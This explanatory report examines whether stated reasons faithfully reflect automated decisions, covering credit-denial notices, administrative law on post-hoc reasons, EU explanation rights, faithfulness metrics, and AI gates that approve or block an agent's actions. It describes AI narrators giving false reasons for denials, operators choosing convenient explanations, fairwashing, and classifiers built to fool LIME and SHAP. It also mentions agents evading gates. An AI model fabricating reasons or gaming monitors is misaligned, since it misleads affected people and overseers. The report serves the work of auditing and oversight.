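In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency and inquiries independently raise the log-odds by 3 and 2.5, respectively.

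| Factor | Share under baseline Shapley | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally. For the history, the first bracket is 4 and the second is 0, so the average is 2. A two-reason notice therefore lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilization alone would remove the whole joint effect, which would improve the score more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

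Ranking factors by the improvement from correcting each one alone would fix this example. But the improvements add up to 13.5, when the difference to be explained is only 9.5, because the joint effect counts twice. And if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight and the explanation omits the penalty. Baseline Shapley would again give each factor half of the penalty.

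Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to treat interactions. The equal split suits a notice meant to apportion responsibility for the score, but it works less well if the applicant is supposed to use the notice to find errors or improve. In this case, a lender can report the split correctly and still leave out the two most useful facts.

Other companies sell tools that generate reasons from learned models. FinRegLab, a research organization, tested such tools in 2023 with the researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Shanklin and colleagues note that those tests assessed the disclosed reasons by different criteria from those implicit in the Wells Fargo procedure. A tool's result in the 2023 tests therefore does not show how it would perform under other criteria. The tests also predate the models that lenders are now studying.

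### Whom the applicant is compared with

Both the traditional methods and baseline Shapley compare the applicant with a reference point. Lenders commonly use one with very high values on every factor, according to Nair and colleagues, who consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant. This would show the smallest change sufficient for approval, but the point differs for every applicant, which makes the procedure harder to explain, and its position depends on an estimated approval boundary.

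Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender denied an application that it might have approved, so the natural comparison is with an applicant who only just passed. The first method in the commentary also makes this comparison. If the lender compares the applicant with a nearly perfect borrower, the notice may list differences that had little to do with falling short of the pass mark.

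Even among people close to the pass mark, the choice of whom to compare a denied applicant with can change the reasons given. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested this in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, using five simulated runs of 300,000 credit records each. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The simulated lender declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each run, they explained 400 denials using a version of baseline Shapley that treated related fields, such as credit limit and balance, as one factor.

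One study compared each declined applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed the approval cutoff. The first group was a random sample, and the second consisted of those whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching from the first group to the second changed the leading reason for denial for 32% of the declined applicants.

Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the learned model with the formula that generated the defaults. With the same comparison groups, the leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants. So the choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors. These percentages come from a simulation, and a real lender's could be higher or lower.

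One applicant in the simulation had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the credit available on revolving accounts, such as credit cards. The random group also used 53% on average, so revolving credit use contributed almost nothing to the gap, and delinquency was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had also been delinquent, but they used only 27% of their revolving credit. Revolving credit use became the leading reason when the applicant was compared with them. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was especially large.

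The applicant's credit history was more than 24 years long, yet its length was the second-largest adverse factor when the applicant was compared with the random group. This happened because Sudjianto and Burakov had built an interaction into the simulated risk that made heavy borrowers with short credit histories less risky. A two-reason notice would have listed delinquency and length of credit history. Regulation B would not require the lender to add that the history was too long.

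A lender that compared applicants with similar applicants might also have trouble with the commentary, which accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of one of the two methods it describes. Comparing applicants with a random group is close to the first method. Using similar applicants instead changes the leading reason for about a third of applicants, so the results are hard to call substantially similar to those of the first method, though they might still match those of the second.

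The paper also distinguishes how much a factor contributes to the score from how much it reveals about risk. Suppose applicants who are otherwise alike have a 10% chance of default, and information about one applicant's credit cards raises the estimate for that applicant to 20%. The information multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, but this does not show how the lender's model used it, or why this applicant scored worse than someone who passed. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore conclude that the change in odds cannot serve as a reason for a denial. A narrator that explained a denial by citing whatever best predicts default would be confusing a factor's predictive value with its effect on the score.

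### The law since 2025

The CFPB addressed learned models directly in two circulars, which are statements of how it reads the law. In Circular 2022-03, it stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered how to use the sample forms properly. The bureau withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance.

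The withdrawal removed the bureau's clearest statements about algorithms, but the underlying duties remain. The commentary still requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they use any scoring system, and it makes no exception for complicated ones. The appendix still warns lenders against ticking the closest phrase.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, changed other parts of the regulation. It took effect on July 21, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule ended liability under the regulation for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added conditions for special credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule did not affect the duty to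 notify applicants or the ban on deliberately treating them differently. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations challenge the rule in court in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

After the change, if a lender scores applicants on a neutral factor that mostly disadvantages one group, an accurate notice will still reveal the factor, but the applicant can no longer use Regulation B to challenge its effect. The notice remains useful against deliberate discrimination, the main target of the original requirement.

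### Applying the credit rules to gates

These rules bind lenders, not gate operators, but an operator can use the same calculations. The invented purchasing gate allows any payment that scores below 50 points, and it denied the $3,200 payment at 65. The highest score it allows is 45, and a payment can reach it in only two ways: a new payee without a purchase order (30 + 15), or a large amount outside working hours (25 + 20). The operator could follow the first method for credit scores and compare the denied payment with those the gate allowed at 45.

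| Payments allowed at 45 points | New payee | Amount | Late hour | No purchase order | Up to two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to new payees without a purchase order | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 | Late hour |
| All large and outside working hours | +30 | −25 | 0 | +15 | New payee, no purchase order |
| Half of each | +15 | −12.5 | +10 | +7.5 | New payee, late hour |

The numbers show how many more points the denied payment received than the average allowed one. All three lists accurately reflect the score, but only the third consists of the two factors that could each have changed the verdict. An operator that did not fix the comparison in advance could pick whichever list looked best. An auditor should ask which past cases the operator used, how it grouped the factors and how many reasons it allowed, and then repeat the calculation.

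The amount does not appear in any of the lists, so the narrator's claim about an unusually large payment is false under every version of the method, even though more than one list is acceptable.

Gates that use fixed phrases can go wrong in the same ways as lenders that use a checklist. Claude Code's notice "Blocked by classifier" resembles a letter telling an applicant that the score was too low, which Regulation B rejects as insufficient. A label such as "[Data Exfiltration]" is more specific, but it can mislead if the gate has to choose from a closed list that lacks the real reason. Adding an "other" option with free text would help, but it would also leave room for invented reasons. It is safer to update the list whenever the gate starts using a new criterion, and to check how often each label appears. If one label covers a large share of very different denials, the gate is probably using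 it as the closest available match.

If the credit rule for gray bands applied to two-step gates such as Claude Code's, a denial would require reasons from both the first pass, which flagged the action, and the second, which denied it. The first pass writes no reasons, so even a perfectly accurate account of the second would be incomplete under that rule.

A gate that relies on a language model has no points to compare, so an operator cannot use either of the commentary's scoring methods. The closest credit rule is the one for human judgment, which requires the reasons to come from what the decision-maker reviewed in the file. A loan officer can mark the relevant pages, but an operator who knows everything in a language model's input still cannot tell from the input alone which parts affected the verdict.

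## Legal duties to give reasons, and the bar on reasons supplied later

Courts that review government decisions face much the same difficulty as someone auditing a language model. They can read the file an official had and the explanation the official gave, but they cannot observe which parts of the file produced the decision. US courts deal with this by judging a federal agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If those reasons are inadequate, courts normally set the decision aside, even if the agency's lawyers have since thought of better ones.

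### The American rule against later reasons

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had paid about $328,000 for some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize the company. The shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganization. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. Its stated reason was that principles the courts had already established barred people in such a position of trust from making these purchases.

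The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such ban. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order on a different ground, that the agency's long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the SEC could have adopted a rule for that reason. But the SEC had not done so, and the Court said the agency's action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

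Courts are more lenient with each other than with agencies. If a lower court reached the right result for a wrong reason, an appeals court can supply the correct legal ground and uphold the judgment. But Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to judge what was fair to investors, so a court that supplied this judgment would have been making the agency's decision for it. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) adds that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and argues that the stricter rule for agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers. A narrator that justifies a gate's denial with a good policy ground the gate did not apply is in the same position as the SEC's lawyers.

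*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a statute that barred federal money for highways through public parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. When residents sued, the department produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as post hoc rationalizations and told the trial court to review the full record that the Secretary had when he decided. If the record did not reveal his reasons, the judge could question the officials involved. But where officials made findings at the time, a court will ask about their thinking only if the challenger has strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior. Caputo cites the case as an example of courts asking whether a decision is plausible rather than whether it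 is correct.

A reason given on time can still be false, as in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce said the 2020 census would ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that the Justice Department made the request only after his department approached it. The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason appeared to be contrived, and sent the decision back. The administration dropped the question within weeks.

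Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a test of faithfulness. The Court also held that the evidence before the Secretary could reasonably support adding the question, so the problem was the mismatch between his stated reason and how he had reached the decision. Much of the proof came from more than 12,000 pages that the government added to its original file during the lawsuit. An auditor who accepted the first file as complete would probably have missed the mismatch. The Court also held that unstated motives alongside a stated reason do not by themselves invalidate an agency's decision.

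*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned whether an agency can defend a decision with reasons it gave later. In 2017 the acting head of the department ended a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had been brought to the country as children, saying the program was unlawful. After a judge found this explanation inadequate, her successor issued a memo that left the decision in place and added new policy reasons. The Supreme Court held that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, for which it may give new reasons. The successor had chosen to defend the old decision, so the Court disregarded the reasons she had added. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the bar on later reasons should exclude only explanations from lawyers and judges, not those from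 the responsible official.

The doctrine often changes the text of a decision but not its outcome. Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, complained that the Court was only making the SEC use "more words". The SEC reached the same result on its second attempt, as Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp* notes, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

The *Chenery* rule excludes reasons an agency supplies after it acts, but it does little to control how the agency produces its reasons before then. An official can decide first and have staff write the justification afterwards, as long as the agency adopts the text when it acts. The rule allows this post-hoc rationalization unless there is evidence of the kind that came out in the census case.

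Strict review of reasons also leads agencies to write defensively. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and came with a 200-page preamble. A preamble that long may contain the reason that mattered, but readers have to search for it.

### What European law requires

European law regulates more directly the reasons that affected people receive. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), the statement must identify the content and the restriction, say whether the platform used automated systems, and say whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms. The platform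 must also give the facts it relied on and be as specific as it reasonably can. An invented reason would therefore break the law, but users can rarely prove that a reason was invented because they have no access to the platform's systems.

For automated decisions about individuals, the EU's highest court set a more demanding standard in February 2025. In Case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that finding then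 asked the EU court what the company had to tell her.

As summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that uses an automated credit assessment must describe to the person assessed "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is more than Regulation B requires of US lenders.

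The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a convincing account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. Under the same ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Gate operators who worry that a full explanation would help an agent evade the gate could similarly give the auditor the full account and the agent a shorter one.

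The right covers automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Most verdicts on a coding agent's commands fall outside it, but a self-employed supplier might be able to invoke it if the purchasing gate kept refusing payments to them.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to an explanation from deployers, the organizations that use an AI system. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment,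 education and essential services.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date but postponed several related rules to December 2, 2027. These include the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Article 86 depends on that classification, so people probably can't rely on it until then. Even after that date, the Act will generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exception also limits Article 86.

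A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, predicts that the new right will have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar one. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organizations, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Much will depend on how courts read "role", because a deployer could truthfully say that a score was one of several factors a manager considered without telling the applicant what had lowered the score.

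### What audits of filed reasons have found

The DSA provides by far the largest body of evidence on what happens when a law requires reasons for automated decisions. Platforms must file their statements of reasons in a public database run by the European Commission. The database has an entry for each decision, whereas earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more (*Automated Transparency*, 2024).

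*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzes all 353.12 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. That is about 41 statements per second, so software must have produced nearly all of them from templates. All the platforms met the formal requirements, which Brandes would call conformance, but most left out optional details that would have been informative.

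Many of the stated grounds are very general. In the 156 million statements examined in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, one of the most common grounds was that the content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, which could describe almost anything a platform does not want to host. Platforms also cite their own terms far more often than a law, which spares them from deciding whether a post is illegal. The citation may still be accurate, since illegal posts usually break the terms as well. But a user whose post broke both cannot tell from the statement which led to its removal.

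The entries on automation are harder to believe. X reported that people had made all of its decisions, although its transparency report described some automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). At least some of these discrepancies may come from different definitions, such as whether a decision counts as "fully automated" if a person can review it later. Platforms often do not explain how they compile their statistics, so outsiders cannot tell whether definitions are the cause.

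The form causes some of the errors because it has no field for an action against an account rather than a post. Platforms have to select "other" and explain the action in free text. Lenders have the same problem when the checklist doesn't include the factor they used.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers 1.58 billion moderation actions over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections, and the earlier concerns about transparency still applied. The reported patterns of moderation barely changed around the vote. Either the platforms had made no real adjustments, or they had made some that the database did not capture.

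All of these findings depend on having many statements. A single entry marked "not automated" is unremarkable, but it becomes suspicious when all of a platform's entries are marked that way and the platform describes its automated tools elsewhere. An auditor can compare a gate's narratives with other records in a similar way. Suppose the invented purchasing gate has denied 1,000 payments and its narrator has cited an unusually large amount for 600 of them. If only 90 of the denied payments in the accounts exceeded $5,000, the auditor can conclude without reading any of the narratives that at least 510 of them are false.

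The comparison needs a second source of information, because the statements alone could look regular even if the narrator always cited the same false ground or varied its grounds in realistic proportions. The DSA database does not contain the posts, so researchers who use it can compare statements with each other and with published totals, but they cannot check whether a post described as spam was spam. A gate's operator, by contrast, has the proposed actions and can give them to the auditor.

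*When Transparency Falls Short* also describes earlier work in which language models added context to filed statements and made the decisions easier to understand. This may help users who are confused by the wording, but the model can only guess at a reason the platform left out.

### The objection that people rationalize too

Gate operators could reasonably object that people do not meet this standard either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice. In other experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same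 explanations as those who had been in it. This suggests that the participants were reporting common beliefs about why people do things, rather than observing their own reasoning.

The psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014) question the stockings result. Position may have mattered only because shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favor the latest one. A shopper who said the last pair felt best could then have been right about the immediate cause of the choice but unaware that the order of viewing had influenced it.

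The work on choice blindness by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) is harder to explain away. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations were similar to those for real choices on measures such as certainty and detail.

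These people were sincere, so searching their emails would not have exposed the error the way it did in the census case. An honest official could be wrong about their own reasons in the same way, even when writing on the day of the decision.

### How far the law's reply carries over to a gate

Courts can meet this objection without requiring officials to know their own minds. The agency must commit to a ground, and a court then tests whether that ground is legally sound and supported by the record. If it fails, the court cannot uphold the decision on another ground, whatever else influenced the official. This encourages agencies to choose grounds they can defend and gives the affected person something definite to challenge. It does not show that the ground caused the decision, and courts do not try to find out except in cases like the census one.

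Courts accept this compromise partly because nobody can repeat the decision. A judge could not have made the Secretary of Commerce decide again without the Justice Department's letter to see whether he would still have added the question. But an operator can resubmit the $3,200 payment with a purchase order attached and see that the gate still denies it. The fact that people rationalize is therefore a weak excuse for a gate whose stated reasons don't match the rule it applied.

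A rerun is informative only if it uses the same version of the gate. If the operator has since updated the model, the rerun shows what the new version would do, much as the second memo in *Regents* gave the views of a new department head. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, an agency would also have to follow a formal process before making any update that counts as a change to the rule the system applies. A gate operator who kept such a dossier and the old versions could rerun a disputed case on the version that originally decided it.

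The legal remedy of sending a decision back for new reasons works less well for gates. An agency that loses in court may need months or years to produce a new decision, so it has good reason to get its grounds right the first time. A narrator can produce a new reason in seconds, and the software in Magistrali and Shani's simulation requested replacements automatically. Sending a verdict back would therefore be almost no deterrent, and might only produce a more convincing explanation.

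The distinction in *Regents* would help here. After a denial, the operator could expand on the stated reason using the points the gate had recorded at the time. To rely on anything else, it would have to run the case again and issue a new verdict with its own date and reasons. The first denial of the $3,200 payment would stay in the log with its unsupported reason, even if the new verdict gave the right one. Without this rule, the operator could overwrite the original reason, and the auditor would never learn how often the gate gives wrong reasons.

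It is less clear what should happen to the action itself. Courts usually cancel a decision whose grounds fail, although they sometimes leave it in force while the agency reconsiders. Automatically reversing a gate's denial would be risky, because the verdict can be correct even when the stated reason is false, and the payment might be going to a fraudster. Until operators can build gates whose stated grounds control the verdict, it is safer to hold the payment and have a person make a new decision. The hold needs a deadline, or a legitimate supplier could wait indefinitely without being given a valid reason.

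## Deciding what a stated reason claims

An auditor has to decide what a stated reason means before rejecting it as false. Suppose the purchasing gate's narrator had explained the $3,200 denial with "denied because of the new payee". This could mean that the gate counted the new payee against the payment, that it would have allowed the same payment to a known payee, that a new payee alone is enough for a denial, or that the new payee contributed more than any other factor. The auditor can tell from the gate's points whether each reading is true.

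| Factor | Did it add points? | Would the verdict have differed without it? | Is it enough for a denial? | Was it the largest share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | yes, 30 | yes, 35 left | no | yes, 46% |
| Late hour | yes, 20 | yes, 45 left | no | no |
| Missing purchase order | yes, 15 | no, 50 left | no | no |
| Amount | no | no | no | no |

The sentence about the new payee is true on three readings and false on one. The same sentence about the missing purchase order is true only if "because of" means that the factor added points. Neither sentence can be judged faithful or unfaithful until someone chooses a reading. The claim about the amount is easier to judge because it is false on every reading.

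### Four tests and their formulas

Researchers have turned these readings into calculations. Each calculation requires a score, s, that rises with the support for the verdict. For the purchasing gate, s is the points total. For a trained classifier, it is usually the probability of the predicted class.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures for a set of selected factors, R. With x as the full case:

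comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the score falls sharply when the stated factors are removed, so the verdict depended on them. For sufficiency, a low value is good because it means that the stated factors alone almost reproduce the original score.

| Reasons stated | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score from them alone | Sufficiency |
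|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, late hour | 15, allow | 50 | 50, deny | 15 |
| Amount, missing purchase order | 50, deny | 15 | 15, allow | 50 |
| New payee | 35, allow | 30 | 30, allow | 35 |

The new payee and the late hour together reach exactly 50 points, and no other pair in this payment does. The two reasons the narrator actually gave fail both tests, because the gate would still deny the payment without them and would not deny it based on them alone.

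A narrative that listed every factor would score perfectly on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between lists of similar length. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues fixed the list length for each dataset at the average length of the evidence that people had marked. The measures also don't penalize a false reason listed with true ones. The amount added no points, so if the narrator had written "new payee, late hour and an unusually large amount", both results would be the same as if it had left the amount out. An auditor therefore also needs to check that the gate counted each stated reason.

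The benchmark also shows that these measures can diverge from human judgment. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of finding the words behind a classifier's answer: attention weights, which the classifier computes when it combines words, and LIME, a tool that fits a simple formula to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the review. The attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the attention weights.

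Two further tests apply to the numbers in an attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how well those numbers predict what happens when the case changes:

infidelity = average over I of {φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)]}²

Here φ is the attribution and I is a change to the case. The term φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values of the measure are better.

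Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of {sum of φᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x with S at baseline)}

S runs over groups of factors of a fixed size, and the baseline is whatever value stands in for "absent". Higher is better.

These two can give different results even for the simple purchasing gate. The table below shows the effect of removing, one at a time, the three factors that added points.

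| Attribution to payee, hour and order | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 25, 20, 20 | 16.7 | 0.94 |
| 3, 2, 1.5 | 411.8 | 1 |

The correlation ignores scale, so numbers that are all a tenth of the right size still get a perfect score. That may be acceptable if the operator only wants to know how the factors compare in size, but it is useless if the agent wants to know whether a change would bring the payment under 50 points. The attribution in the middle row is much better for that.

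The choice of baseline also matters. Bhatt and colleagues note that some researchers pick a baseline where the model's output is near zero, and others use the average of the training data. If most of the company's payments lack a purchase order, replacing that factor with its usual value leaves the order missing, so the comparison attributes none of the 15 points to the missing order.

Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester makes tiny changes to one factor, it is the gradient, the local slope of the score. If the tester removes one whole factor at a time, it is the drop in the score from each removal. If the tester uses a particular weighting over groups of factors, it is the Shapley value, the basis of the method proposed for credit denials.

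Their paper also measures sensitivity, which is how much an explanation shifts when the case barely changes. An explanation that never changes, such as Claude Code's "Blocked by classifier", would get the best possible score, so stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Why good tests can rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to see what separates these tests. In their framework, a faithfulness criterion is a combination of three choices: which comparisons to make, what response from the model counts as agreement, and how to combine the results. They write this as

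Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ∼ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

where e is the explanation, ν the set of comparisons with their weights, ω one comparison, ℓ the rule for agreement and A the method of combining. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with the stated factors removed, and counts a larger drop as better agreement. Infidelity makes many comparisons, counts a smaller prediction error as better, and takes the average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form without altering how any of them ranks explanations.

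They then prove that three of the criteria can contradict one another about the same verdict. Their constructed case has four factors and a score of 20. Removing factors 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compare three attributions, labeled A, B and C here. The tests for selected factors use the two highest-ranked factors in each attribution.

| | Attribution | Top two factors | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
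|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A has the best infidelity, zero, because it matches the four single drops exactly. B has the best sufficiency because factors 2 and 3 score 7 points without the others, whereas factors 1 and 2 score only 1. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing factors 3 and 4 leaves only factors 1 and 2, which lowers the score to 1.

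The example uses an ordinary model, in which adding a factor never lowers the score, but it does require factors that interact. In the purchasing gate, where points add up, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always total 65, so they can never rank two lists in opposite orders. That agreement in ranking isn't guaranteed for a language model. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in practice.

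Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because they share an incomplete requirement. All of them require an explanation's claim to match the model's behavior, but a reader can't tell from a list of factors whether the claim is that the verdict depended on those factors or that they were enough for it. Shanklin and colleagues reject the alternatives that the criteria are imperfect measurements of one quantity, which better measurement would bring together, or that they rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, which would make the dispute about the concept.

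They propose making the choice based on the explanation's purpose, its form and any rules about what it must disclose. This is persuasive, though these criteria may only narrow the options. In their credit example, the purpose of the notice helped determine which comparison to use but not how to treat interacting factors.

### From lists of factors to free text

The framework treats the model as fixed and tests it only by changing the input. It covers attributions and selected factors, so an auditor has to translate a narrative into one of these forms first. "An unusually large amount and a missing purchase order" becomes a set of two factors, but the translation drops "unusually", which makes a claim about other payments. It also leaves unclear whether the narrator's "and" meant that the two reasons were enough together or that each was enough alone.

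Some narratives cite something that is absent, so the auditor has nothing to remove. If a coding gate blocks a deletion because "the user never approved it", the auditor has to test that reason by adding an approval. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* is an early attempt to extend sufficiency and comprehensiveness to explanations in ordinary language, for tasks that combine images and text. Any such extension depends on how auditors translate the explanation into factors, and two careful auditors could translate the same sentence differently. They should write down the factors and their reading of the sentence before they look at any results.

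### When several grounds were each enough

Suppose the agent proposes another payment at 23:00 to a new payee without a purchase order, this time for $6,000. All four factors now count, and the payment scores 90. Removing the new payee leaves 60 points, and removing any other single factor leaves more, so the gate would still deny the payment. An auditor who removed one factor at a time would conclude that no single factor had caused the denial.

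The simplest version is a gate with two absolute prohibitions, both of which apply. Either one alone would block the action, so each has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. The credit penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse has the same structure.

Testing groups of factors solves part of the problem. For the $6,000 payment, any of three minimal sets is enough for a denial: the new payee with the amount, the new payee with the late hour, or the other three factors without the new payee. Reversing the verdict requires removing either the new payee and any one other factor, or both the amount and the late hour. Naming "a new payee and a late hour" would accurately report a sufficient set. But if the agent responded by waiting until morning, the payment would still score 70 points and be denied, so the agent would need to be told a set of factors whose removal changes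 the verdict.

An auditor looking for improper grounds instead needs to test whether the gate counted a factor at all. Suppose again that the 30 points really go to payees with foreign names. The operator could truthfully reply that the $6,000 payment would have failed anyway. This defends the verdict, but the foreign name still added a third of the points. To see its effect, the auditor may need a case where the other factors are weaker.

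Changing the input cannot always show which ground produced a denial. When two prohibitions apply to a request, a rule engine that stops at its first match never evaluates the second, so only the first produces the denial. If an auditor removes the ground for the first, the second matches and the verdict stays the same, as it would if the engine had applied both. Only a record of the steps the engine ran can distinguish the two cases.

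### When the decider chooses the method

If several readings are legitimate, an operator can look at the results and then pick the most convenient reading. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the system, from adversarial ones, where the party giving the explanation would rather nobody contested the decision. A gate's operator is in a cooperative setting when debugging and an adversarial one when a supplier complains.

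They found that a common type of model, applied to a German credit dataset with 20 features, left more than 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from for every person. Each described a change that would have reversed the decision. Explanations can also look meaningful when there is nothing to explain. Using a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy and trained the same classifier on random labels. SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, produced explanations for the two that were hard to tell apart.

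They conclude that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision, and that explanations computed afterwards therefore cannot meet the law's aims in adversarial settings. The first conclusion seems right, but it doesn't make the narrator's claim about the amount true. It does let an operator choose which true statement to give. With the foreign-name rule in place, the operator could explain the $3,200 denial by saying that the payment would have gone through during working hours, which is accurate but hides the bias.

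Earlier work had shown that a dishonest operator could do more than select. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, searched automatically for simple sets of rules that closely reproduced an unfair model's decisions but looked fairer than the model. The operator could then present those rules as the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender but received innocent explanations from both tools. The tools submit artificial variations of a case, which the classifiers could recognize and answer with a harmless rule.

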